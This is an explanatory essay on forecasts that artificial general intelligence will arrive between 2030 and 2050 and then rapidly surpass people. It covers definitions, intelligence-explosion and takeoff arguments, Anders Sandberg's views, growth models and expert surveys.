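# The case for artificial general intelligence between 2030 and 2050 and a rapid rise beyond human level

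## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Nobody has built one, and researchers have disagreed for decades about when somebody will and what would happen next. The futurist Anders Sandberg and others have proposed that machines could match human intelligence between 2030 and 2050 and could soon afterwards exceed it many times over.

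That answer contains two separate claims. The arrival claim is that AGI could come between 2030 and 2050. The growth claim is that AGI, once it exists, could soon become orders of magnitude more capable than people, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The growth claim doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Someone could expect AGI only in 2090 and still expect it to far surpass people within months. Someone else could expect AGI in 2035, followed by decades of slow improvement because each further gain takes more work than the last. The arrival claim's window excludes early dates such as 2028 as well as late ones such as 2070.

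A recent dispute concerns this distinction. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI was speeding up AI research at the company Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took this as strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research by itself, but as only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. For Davidson, that acceleration depends on whether the loop of AI improving AI is strong enough to speed itself up even if the amount of computing power stays fixed. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) saw no evidence for the growth claim in the METR report. Tadepalli finds it plausible, but not certain, that an AI that excels at AI research would still lack data from every other field and that collecting it would slow progress. In Tadepalli's view, people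 who already believed in this bottleneck have no reason to change their minds because AI research is going faster.

### AGI, human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines it as a system that performs like the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, defines it as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a stricter milestone, an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system could match the median person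 years before it matched the top experts.

Survey researchers prefer the term human-level (or high-level) machine intelligence (HLMI), which means roughly the same as AGI. Its definition also varies. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Katja Grace and colleagues used a much more demanding definition, asking about machines that outperform humans at every task.

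In the survey of AI researchers that Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, the median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2047, while for "full automation of labor" it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues cite this 69-year gap as a sign of how strongly forecasts depend on definitions. The gap is odd because jobs are made up of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. At least some of the difference probably reflects how people respond to the wording rather than a considered view about machines. The same survey gives one date inside the 2030 to 2050 window and another long after it, and a newspaper could report either as the year when experts expect AI to equal people.

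Forecasts also differ in which event they date. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that developed it, from when widespread products use it, and both from when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The arrival claim is about when the capability first exists.

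Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. This excludes programs such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman at one board game. "Greatly" is vague, and two attempts to make it precise differ widely. The AI Futures Project compares the machine with individuals, and requires its lead over the best humans to be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Genewein and colleagues compare it with organisations. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it finishes perhaps ten times sooner. A machine could pass the first test and fail the second, so two people who watched the same events could disagree about whether superintelligence had arrived.

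As of December 2026, AI is superhuman in many respects, but Genewein and colleagues judge that it is not yet general enough to count as AGI. AI systems have produced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups, formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They have also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. They cannot yet replace the human researchers at an AI company, and their abilities remain uneven across tasks.

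### How to read a forecast

Careful forecasters usually give three dates rather than a single year, by which they think the event is 10, 50 and 90 percent likely to have happened. The 50 percent date is the median. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085 as his dates for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company.

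Those three dates mean that Lifland saw a 10 percent chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, a 50 percent chance by mid-2032, and a 10 percent chance that it would come after 2085 or never. Reporting the forecast only as "2032" leaves out that 40 percent of the probability falls in the five years before that date and another 40 percent is spread over the next fifty years or more.

The median also doesn't show how much probability lies between 2030 and 2050, which is what matters for the arrival claim. If probability builds up evenly between Lifland's three dates, about 30 percent falls before 2030, about 33 percent between 2030 and 2050, and about 37 percent later or never. The odds are then two to one against arrival in the window, even though the median falls inside it. The real curve probably flattens after the median, which would move some of the late probability into the window.

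Such a forecast is hard to prove wrong. Lifland gave even odds of an automated coder by 2033, so the forecast would not be refuted if none exists by then. The usual check is calibration, which means that about one in ten of the events a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance should happen. Checking this takes many settled forecasts, and AGI will arrive at most once. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of settled forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field.

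Forecasts also depend on conditions and become outdated. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given the milestone a 50 percent chance of being reached before 2029.

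### Good's intelligence explosion

The modern form of the growth claim comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. Vernor Vinge later quoted the core of the argument, which is only a few sentences long, in the essay *Technological Singularity*.

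Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

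Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, so Good's prediction of when one would arrive was wrong. This doesn't affect the argument about rapid growth, which describes what follows once such a machine exists.

Good's argument has a gap, however, in its claim that machines designing better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. His definition guarantees that the machine can design a better one, but not that the better machine will find the next improvement sooner. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, and the difficulty grows faster than the designers' ability, then machines will keep improving machines, but more and more slowly. Later writers therefore need two terms. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is recursive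 self-improvement that speeds itself up instead of levelling off.

Good's argument also starts from a higher level of ability than present-day versions. They start from AGI, which only matches people, while he started from an ultraintelligent machine, which already outperforms the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The growth claim must therefore cover the rise from human level to Good's starting point as well as what happens after it.

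### Takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and most disputes about the growth claim are about how long it takes. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, according to Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 6*.

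Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, use the same words for different lengths of time. They call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. Takeoffs of six months and five years are both moderate in Bostrom's scheme, but in theirs the first is fast and the second is slow.

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed based on economic growth rather than on the machine itself. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* reports that he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast.

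Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than any world economic growth in living memory. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, while world output now grows by around 3 percent a year and needs more than two decades to double. The reasoning behind the test is that a cruder version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so it arrives earlier, and is already worth a lot of money. If so, economic growth should surge well before superintelligence. People who expect a fast takeoff in this sense think that weaker systems will change rather little before the strong one arrives, or that the strong one will follow too soon for the economy to respond.

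The two tests can classify the same events differently. Suppose that AI goes from human level to superintelligence in three years, mostly inside a few companies, and that world output doubles in the year after that. This takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's test but fast by Christiano's, because no four-year doubling finished before the one-year doubling. Christiano may now expect something like this himself. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he predicts very rapid AI progress very soon.

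Current usage is looser than either definition. Most people now call a takeoff fast if it takes about a year or less, and they measure from whatever starting point suits their model. The AI Futures Project measures from the automated coder, which may come some time before AGI. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30 percent chance of reaching superintelligence in under one year from that point and a 60 percent chance in under three. The group's model, run with Lifland's own settings, had produced 26 and 43 percent. Lifland raised the figures mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

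### What "a thousand times smarter" could mean

A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude, and a millionfold increase is six. Such increases have a clear meaning for computing power because it has a unit, the FLOP, which is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Researchers give the computation used to train an AI model as a total number of FLOP and the power of a chip or a brain as a number of FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second takes about 28 hours to perform 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

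Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so forecasters often use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade.

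Intelligence has no unit like the FLOP. IQ scores rank people against one another, so an IQ of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked whether a machine that computes twice as many square roots as another in the same time is twice as smart, or smarter by some fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead.

Genewein and colleagues base their definitions partly on the Legg–Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence. It averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on simpler tasks. Nobody can calculate it exactly. The score also has a maximum, so a machine could score a thousand times higher than a person only if the person scored below a thousandth of that maximum. On this scale, a machine "a thousand times smarter than a human" might be impossible.

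More computing power does not settle the matter either, because nobody knows how much ability a given increase in compute produces. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that ability grows in proportion to effective compute, or that each equal step in ability requires multiplying compute by a constant factor. If that factor is ten, a thousandfold increase in compute produces three steps.

The multiplier could apply to speed, the number of copies or the quality of thought, and the choice of measure can change the answer enormously. METR (2026) published a deliberately simple model of AI progress. In most of its simulations, the efficiency of AI rises between 1,000-fold and 10,000,000-fold by 2035, while research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold.

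## How Anders Sandberg and other futurists argue for it

Anders Sandberg, born in 1972, is a Swedish computational neuroscientist. His doctorate at Stockholm University was on neural-network models of human memory, as Danaylov (2012) notes in *Anders Sandberg*. He spent many years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom was a colleague, and now works at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. He calls himself a transhumanist, meaning he wants people to use technology to live longer and think better. He is also fairly hopeful about AI. Erik Zalitis, host of IT-säkerhetspodden's *Anders Sandberg om allt du behöver veta om AI 2026* (2026), introduces him as someone who considers its problems solvable.

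### What Sandberg has said about timing and speed

Sandberg is not known to have given the 2030 to 2050 window in any paper, talk or interview, so there is no basis for quoting it as his forecast. In 2011 he and Bostrom asked people at an Oxford conference when human-level AI would arrive, but the dates they collected were the participants' estimates.

Sandberg's own closest thing to a forecast is much vaguer. In *When AI Takes Over*, an undated interview for the magazine *Vision* from his Oxford years, Hulme asked him when AGI would arrive. Sandberg replied that people had long been predicting it in 20 to 30 years, and that most such predictions had failed. He favoured "an extremely broad probability distribution" in which AGI might come in a decade, in many decades or in hundreds of years. That range includes 2030 to 2050 but doesn't single it out. Sandberg added that people should assume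 AGI will come fairly soon, because safeguards have to be ready before it does. Someone who expected AGI in 2150 could give the same advice about preparation.

The 2030 date in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (July 2025) came from the host, Gus Docker. He suggested assuming that superintelligence arrives that year so that he and Sandberg could discuss what happens next, and Sandberg's answers about 2040 all depend on that assumption.

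In the interview, Sandberg himself discussed timing in terms of reliability. An AI with a constant chance of going wrong in each minute of work can finish only fairly short tasks, but it can finish longer ones as that chance falls. He compared this with the failing valves of early computers, a problem that the mathematician John von Neumann solved by replacing each component with three and taking a majority vote. If each component fails independently a tenth of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time, and repeating this lowers the figure further. Sandberg thinks AI has a similar threshold, beyond which unreliable AIs can be combined into a very reliable system. He thinks AI might cross it "in the next few years", but said that nobody knows where it is. The comparison is imperfect because copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake, and then voting doesn't help.

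Sandberg separates how fast AI might improve from how fast it would change the world. In slides for IJCAI 2013, a large AI conference, he saw no reason to think that human intelligence is a ceiling, or that AI will be slow to go from "village idiot to Einstein". In the Future of Life Institute interview, he listed things that even a superintelligence could not speed up much, such as cargo ships, building permits and data centre construction. He thought that ten years after superintelligence the world might look surprisingly similar on the surface. The two views are compatible, since AI could pass through the human range quickly while the world economy took years to change.

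### Nine meanings of "singularity"

Futurists often discuss rapid AI progress under the name "technological singularity", a term that has caused much confusion. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of the term in the literature.

| Meaning | What it claims | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Ray Kurzweil |
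| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more technology | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Somebody creates an intelligence greater than ours | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to foresee | Vernor Vinge |
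| Phase transition | Society shifts to a new form of organisation | Valentin Turchin |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Didier Sornette |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down | Theodore Modis |
| Infinite progress | Progress becomes infinite in a finite time | Almost nobody |

Two people who both predict a singularity in the 2040s may therefore disagree about what will happen. Someone who means an intelligence explosion expects progress to take off in that decade, while someone who means an inflexion point expects it to start slowing down. Superintelligence could also emerge without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a model, based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from a very low level. People barely notice the rise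 while machines are far below them, but because the human range is narrow, the machines then pass through it in a short time.

Most of the overview is about mathematical models of growth, many of which reduce to the equation dX/dt = gX<sup>φ</sup>. X is the stock of knowledge or technology, g sets the pace, and φ (phi) describes how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Knowledge grows exponentially if φ is exactly 1, and more slowly than that if φ is below 1. If φ is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and X becomes infinite at a definite date. For example, if knowledge starts at 1 and grows by 3 percent a year at first, with φ at 1.5 it becomes infinite after about 67 years.

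Nothing real becomes infinite, but Sandberg thinks the economists who reject such equations for that reason are too hasty. The equations for gravity also produce infinities in places, and physicists take these as signs that the theory has reached its limits there. Likewise, an infinite value in a growth model suggests that something the model leaves out will become important before that date. The model may still be accurate until then.

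Sandberg's two main conclusions from the models were that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth, and that growth would probably become extremely rapid if people could copy minds cheaply, whether as AI or as brain emulations (detailed simulations of human brains). But he also found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". He called this perhaps the most important and hardest problem in the field, because solving it seems to require a way to bound what superhuman minds can do. Yudkowsky later quoted the remark in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, an attempt to start filling the gap. So when Sandberg wrote the overview, he had theoretical support for very fast economic growth, but much less for the claim that machines would soon be orders of magnitude more capable than people.

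### The argument in four premises

Sandberg, in *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid* ("The AI race defines our future"), an essay of 16 November 2026 for the Swedish engineering academy IVA, gives the core of the argument for recursive self-improvement in a few lines. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. AI can eventually do whatever people can do with their minds.
2. AI research is one of those things.
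3. Companies can copy AI researchers cheaply.
4. Therefore AI progress speeds up.

Sandberg accepts the first premise in principle. He told Hulme that he doesn't think there is anything a human mind can do that a machine cannot. Many people find this plausible because the brain is a physical system, but the premise gives no date beyond "eventually". The arrival claim also needs evidence about timing, such as expert forecasts, estimates of the brain's computing power or trends in AI performance. Sandberg's essay cites one such trend, the progress of language models in programming. Within this decade, they have gone from completing lines of code to writing mediocre programs, and then to carrying out whole programming projects, including the testing.

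The premise about AI research follows logically from the one before it, since an AI that can do everything can also do AI research. In practice, AI could take over much of AI research while it is still worse than people at many other jobs, because AI companies are especially keen to automate programming. To find out, researchers have to test AI on real research, including choosing what to study. Sandberg cites figures from Anthropic, where AI led 1 percent of research projects in January 2026 and 26 percent in August. He warns that this does not necessarily make the results much better, because it is easy to write more code than anyone needs.

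AI researchers differ from human ones most clearly in that they can be copied cheaply. Sandberg writes that a company can start them in the cloud quickly, without a long search for candidates. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff made a similar point in 1985, that training the first capable machine may be very expensive but copying it spreads the cost. Sandberg also describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines that can replace human workers raise economic growth at least tenfold, so that the economy doubles in months. The model doesn't assume that faster economic growth speeds up technological progress, so cheap copies could transform the economy even without an intelligence explosion. Supporting the premise requires data on the cost of running an AI researcher compared with a salary, and on how many copies the available chips can run.

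The first three premises alone don't imply that progress speeds up, because discoveries may become harder to make. Good's argument has the same gap. Sandberg's overview includes Rescher's law, which holds that the total number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of the total investment. If AI research followed this law, investment that doubled every year would produce first-rate findings at a constant rate. Judging whether progress would speed up therefore requires measuring how much extra progress extra research effort produces. In the essay, Sandberg cites the METR finding that Davidson and Tadepalli interpret so differently, and reports it as showing that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

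Informed people disagree mostly about this last step. In a July interview, Toby Ord thought that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away (Wiblin, 2026). But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects it to produce superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, and he has long argued that models lack basic learning abilities. He can hold both views because his forecast depends much more on where AI research leads than on how useful present models are in an ordinary office.

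Even if all four steps hold, the growth claim also requires that improvement not stop soon after human level. In his 2013 slides, Sandberg uses chimpanzees as a reminder of how much power a modest advantage in intelligence can bring. That is a good reason to take slightly superhuman machines seriously, but it gives little evidence about whether machines a thousand times more capable are possible or how long they would take to build.

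### Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the idea of the singularity, gave the earliest range. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) recalled saying in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030. He stood by those dates, which end in the year the 2030–2050 forecast begins.

Vinge argued by analogy. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each change in the real world over generations. People can try out ideas in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a machine that could run such trials much faster still would be as far ahead of us as we are of other animals. The analogy makes a large jump in speed easy to imagine, but gives no reason to expect it by 2030.

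Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his dates on the falling price of computing. In *Robot* (1999), he expected robots with human-scale computing power and reasoning around 2040. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) reconstructed the argument that Moravec shared with Solomonoff and Vinge. It holds that computers more powerful than a human brain will be cheap within several decades, and that programmers will then probably need no more than two decades to write software for human-level AI, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. That date is part of the argument they examined, not Sandberg's own forecast.

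The claim about hardware rests on a long and fairly regular trend, but the two decades for the software are a guess about how hard an unsolved problem is. Any change in that guess shifts the predicted date by the same number of years.

Kurzweil, an inventor and author, is best known for predicting in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that AI would pass as human in conversation in 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. He relied on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each generation of technology helps to build the next, and that when one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. Moravec's argument required the price of computing to keep falling for a few more decades. Kurzweil generalised from computing to all technology and even to biological evolution, a far more ambitious claim that is harder to test.

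The two men's equations also lead to different futures. In Moravec's simplest model, as Sandberg presents it, computer speed rises exponentially with the world's knowledge. While people do the research, they add knowledge at a steady rate, so computers improve exponentially, as they had for decades. Once computers do the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed and becomes infinite at a definite date. Moravec thought this link between knowledge and speed was far too optimistic, but found that several weaker links had the same result.

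Kurzweil's equations give a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. This growth is extremely fast but never becomes infinite, because Kurzweil assumes that the resources available for computing grow at a fixed exponential rate, however much knowledge there is. Sandberg sees no clear reason for this assumption. If more knowledge also made those resources grow faster, Kurzweil's equations would reach infinity much as Moravec's do. Kurzweil tentatively ruled out such growth because he considered infinite information very unlikely.

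Solomonoff modelled how quickly progress could accelerate once machines reach roughly human ability in computer science. From then on, money buys machines that join the human researchers, and the larger this combined workforce is, the faster computing power per dollar doubles. At the start it doubles every four years. If spending in the first year buys as much research ability as all human computer scientists have together, the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21, so a 99 percent cut makes the wait less than five times as long. But Solomonoff assumes that a larger workforce shortens the doubling time in proportion, and Rescher's law casts doubt on this. The model also gives no calendar date, because its timeline begins only when the machines exist.

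Recent forecasters who reason this way often name earlier years than Moravec did. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than even odds that before 2029 an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert. The AI researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20 percent, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

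### The record of dated predictions

Predictions of human-level AI have a poor record. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and the predictions of AGI "in 20 to 30 years" that Sandberg mentioned to Hulme had mostly failed by the time he spoke. In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that experts' predictions of when AI would arrive looked much like those of non-experts, and much like older predictions that had already failed. Sandberg's 2013 slides also rated amateurs and experts as about equally good at predicting AI, so a futurist's reputation is a poor guide to whether their forecast is right.

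Fitting a curve to history can produce misleading forecasts. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, and put that date in the title of their paper. Population had stopped following the curve by the 1970s, and the date has now passed. Sandberg lists other cases, including an equation by Gerald Hawkins for the great shifts in human thought, which converges on 2053 and rests on five data points. He suspects two biases in such work. People remember recent events better than distant ones, so recent events seem more important and history seems to be speeding up. People who already believe in a singularity are also more likely to fit curves that contain one.

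In the 1990s Sandberg belonged to the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list whose members expected a singularity in the 2040s. He told the Future of Life Institute that they were "really wrong about the speed". Life extension advanced much more slowly than they had hoped. They were optimistic about AI but didn't expect breakthroughs, and the success of large neural networks in the 2010s surprised them as much as everyone else. He concluded that a futurist should try to understand what drives change, since even correct predictions may come true in a different order than expected.

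The failed predictions show that futurists' dates are unreliable, but not that AGI is further away than futurists believe. AGI doesn't exist yet, so every prediction whose date has passed was too early, and nobody can score the others yet. If AGI arrived in 2028, Moravec's prediction of 2040 would turn out to have been too late.

A date from Vinge, Kurzweil or Sandberg should thus change a reader's own estimate very little, whether it is early or late. Their arguments deserve more weight, because other people can check the premises. In his slides, Sandberg rates predictability as good within an era of technology and "lousy" between eras. Extrapolation therefore has a reasonable chance of getting the decade right if AGI needs only more of what has worked since the 2010s. If AGI needs another surprise on the scale of deep learning, forecasts will probably be about as unreliable as they have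 been in the past.

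## Surveys and forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Researchers have long asked many people when AGI will arrive and taken the median, because a single futurist's date is weak evidence. The expert surveys that asked about human-level machines between 2011 and 2023 mostly gave medians between 2040 and 2061, so the 2030 to 2050 window overlaps the earlier part of that range. Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 range from the next few years to the middle of the century.

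### Conference polls from 1972 to 2013

Experts were once more doubtful, according to older polls that Müller and Bostrom (2016) collected in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence. The most common answer, from 25 percent, was more than 50 years, while 17 percent chose 20 years. In 2006 the organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College asked their audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 percent chose more than 50 years and the same share chose never. Only 11 percent chose 26 to 50 years, or roughly 2032 to 2056.

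Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, got much earlier dates from a different audience, the attendees of a January 2011 Oxford conference on machine intelligence. Thirty-five people, about 41 percent of those present, filled in the questionnaire. It defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Assuming no global catastrophe halted progress, the median dates for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of such a machine were 2028, 2050 and 2150.

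The earliest year anyone gave for a 50 percent chance of AGI was 2030, and the median was 2050. About half of the people who named a year therefore chose one in that range, and someone could easily have summarized this poll as "2030 to 2050." The other answers ran as late as 3050, and two people thought AGI was impossible.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt". The participants had chosen to attend a conference on the subject, and some had come in groups whose members probably shared the same views. The questionnaire also asked how likely IBM's computer Watson was to win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median answer was 64.5 percent, and Watson won, but this is little evidence that the participants could forecast forty years ahead.

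In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 replied. It asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for a 50 percent chance and 2075 for a 90 percent chance. The average year for a 50 percent chance was much later, 2081, because a few people gave very late years and nobody could give a year in the past to offset them.

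One group strongly influenced the overall median of 2040. People who had attended two Oxford conferences on AGI supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median was also 2040. The median was 2048 among participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most cited authors in AI. For AI researchers in general, 2050 is probably the fairer summary.

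### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, writing to researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues rather than polling conference audiences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, as the largest survey of AI researchers so far. Grace and her colleagues use a demanding definition of HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition concerns whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone adopts them.

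Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047. The 50 percent date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. It moved 13 years earlier in the roughly fourteen months between the last two surveys, a period in which ChatGPT came out.

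As with Lifland's forecast, a median inside the window doesn't mean that most of the probability falls there. If probability builds up evenly between the dates respondents gave, about 36 percent falls between 2030 and 2050 in the 2011 poll, about 34 percent in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and slightly more than a third in the 2023 survey. The experts as a group considered the window plausible but thought arrival outside it about twice as likely, so none of these surveys supports calling it their prediction.

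### What the same experts expected after HLMI

Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years. The median answers were 10 percent and 75 percent. The medians were lower among the most cited AI authors, at 5 and 50 percent, and higher among AGI conference attendees, at 15 and 90 percent.

Grace and colleagues asked a similar question about AI vastly better than humans across all professions. In 2023 the median estimates were a 10 percent chance of such AI within two years of HLMI and a 60 percent chance within 30 years. In 2016 they were 10 percent and 50 percent. In both years, experts thought a fast takeoff from HLMI was unlikely, but that superintelligence was at least as likely as not within a generation of it.

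The answers don't fit the definitions very well. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people is already superhuman, so it is closer to superintelligence than one that matches a typical person in most professions. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey should have given higher odds of superintelligence within 30 years than Müller and Bostrom's did, but they gave lower odds. Many people probably answered with a general idea of "human-level AI" in mind rather than the exact definition they were given.

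Grace and colleagues also presented respondents with the argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct. Yet the median chance of a dramatic speed-up in global technology within two years of HLMI was only 20 percent, rising to 80 percent within 30 years. The two answers are compatible if the speed-up takes three or four years, but the contrast also suggests that people find the argument more convincing when it is spelled out. None of these questions was about machines a thousand times more capable than people, so the surveys provide little evidence for the strongest version of the growth claim.

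### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The website Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, and its question about AGI has attracted nearly 2,000. In 2020 the median forecast put AGI 50 years away, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the median date was 2039, and in 2025 it was 2031. By February 2026 it had moved later, to 2033, with a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029.

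Metaculus counts a system as AGI if it meets four conditions, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict, because an AI that could do any office job would fail if it couldn't handle physical objects, but also too lenient, because an AI that passed might still be unable to carry out long projects or make new scientific discoveries. The forecasters also chose to take part and seem unusually interested in AI.

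The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting political and economic events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

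The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median of 2047. In 2022, a different group of superforecasters gave only a 25 percent chance of AGI by about 2048, using the Metaculus definition.

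The 2050 date depends on the condition "if that happens", so the date without that condition is later. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so the experts' answers imply a 40 percent chance by 2050 and a 50 percent chance only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two separate questions. The 2050 date could also be later than the arrival of AGI, because the question requires a majority of the panel to recognise that AGI exists.

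| Who answered | When | What they dated | 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference attendees | 2011 | Machines can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
| Four groups of experts | 2012–13 | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Published AI researchers | 2016 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Published AI researchers | 2022 | Same | 2060 |
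| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Same | 2047 |
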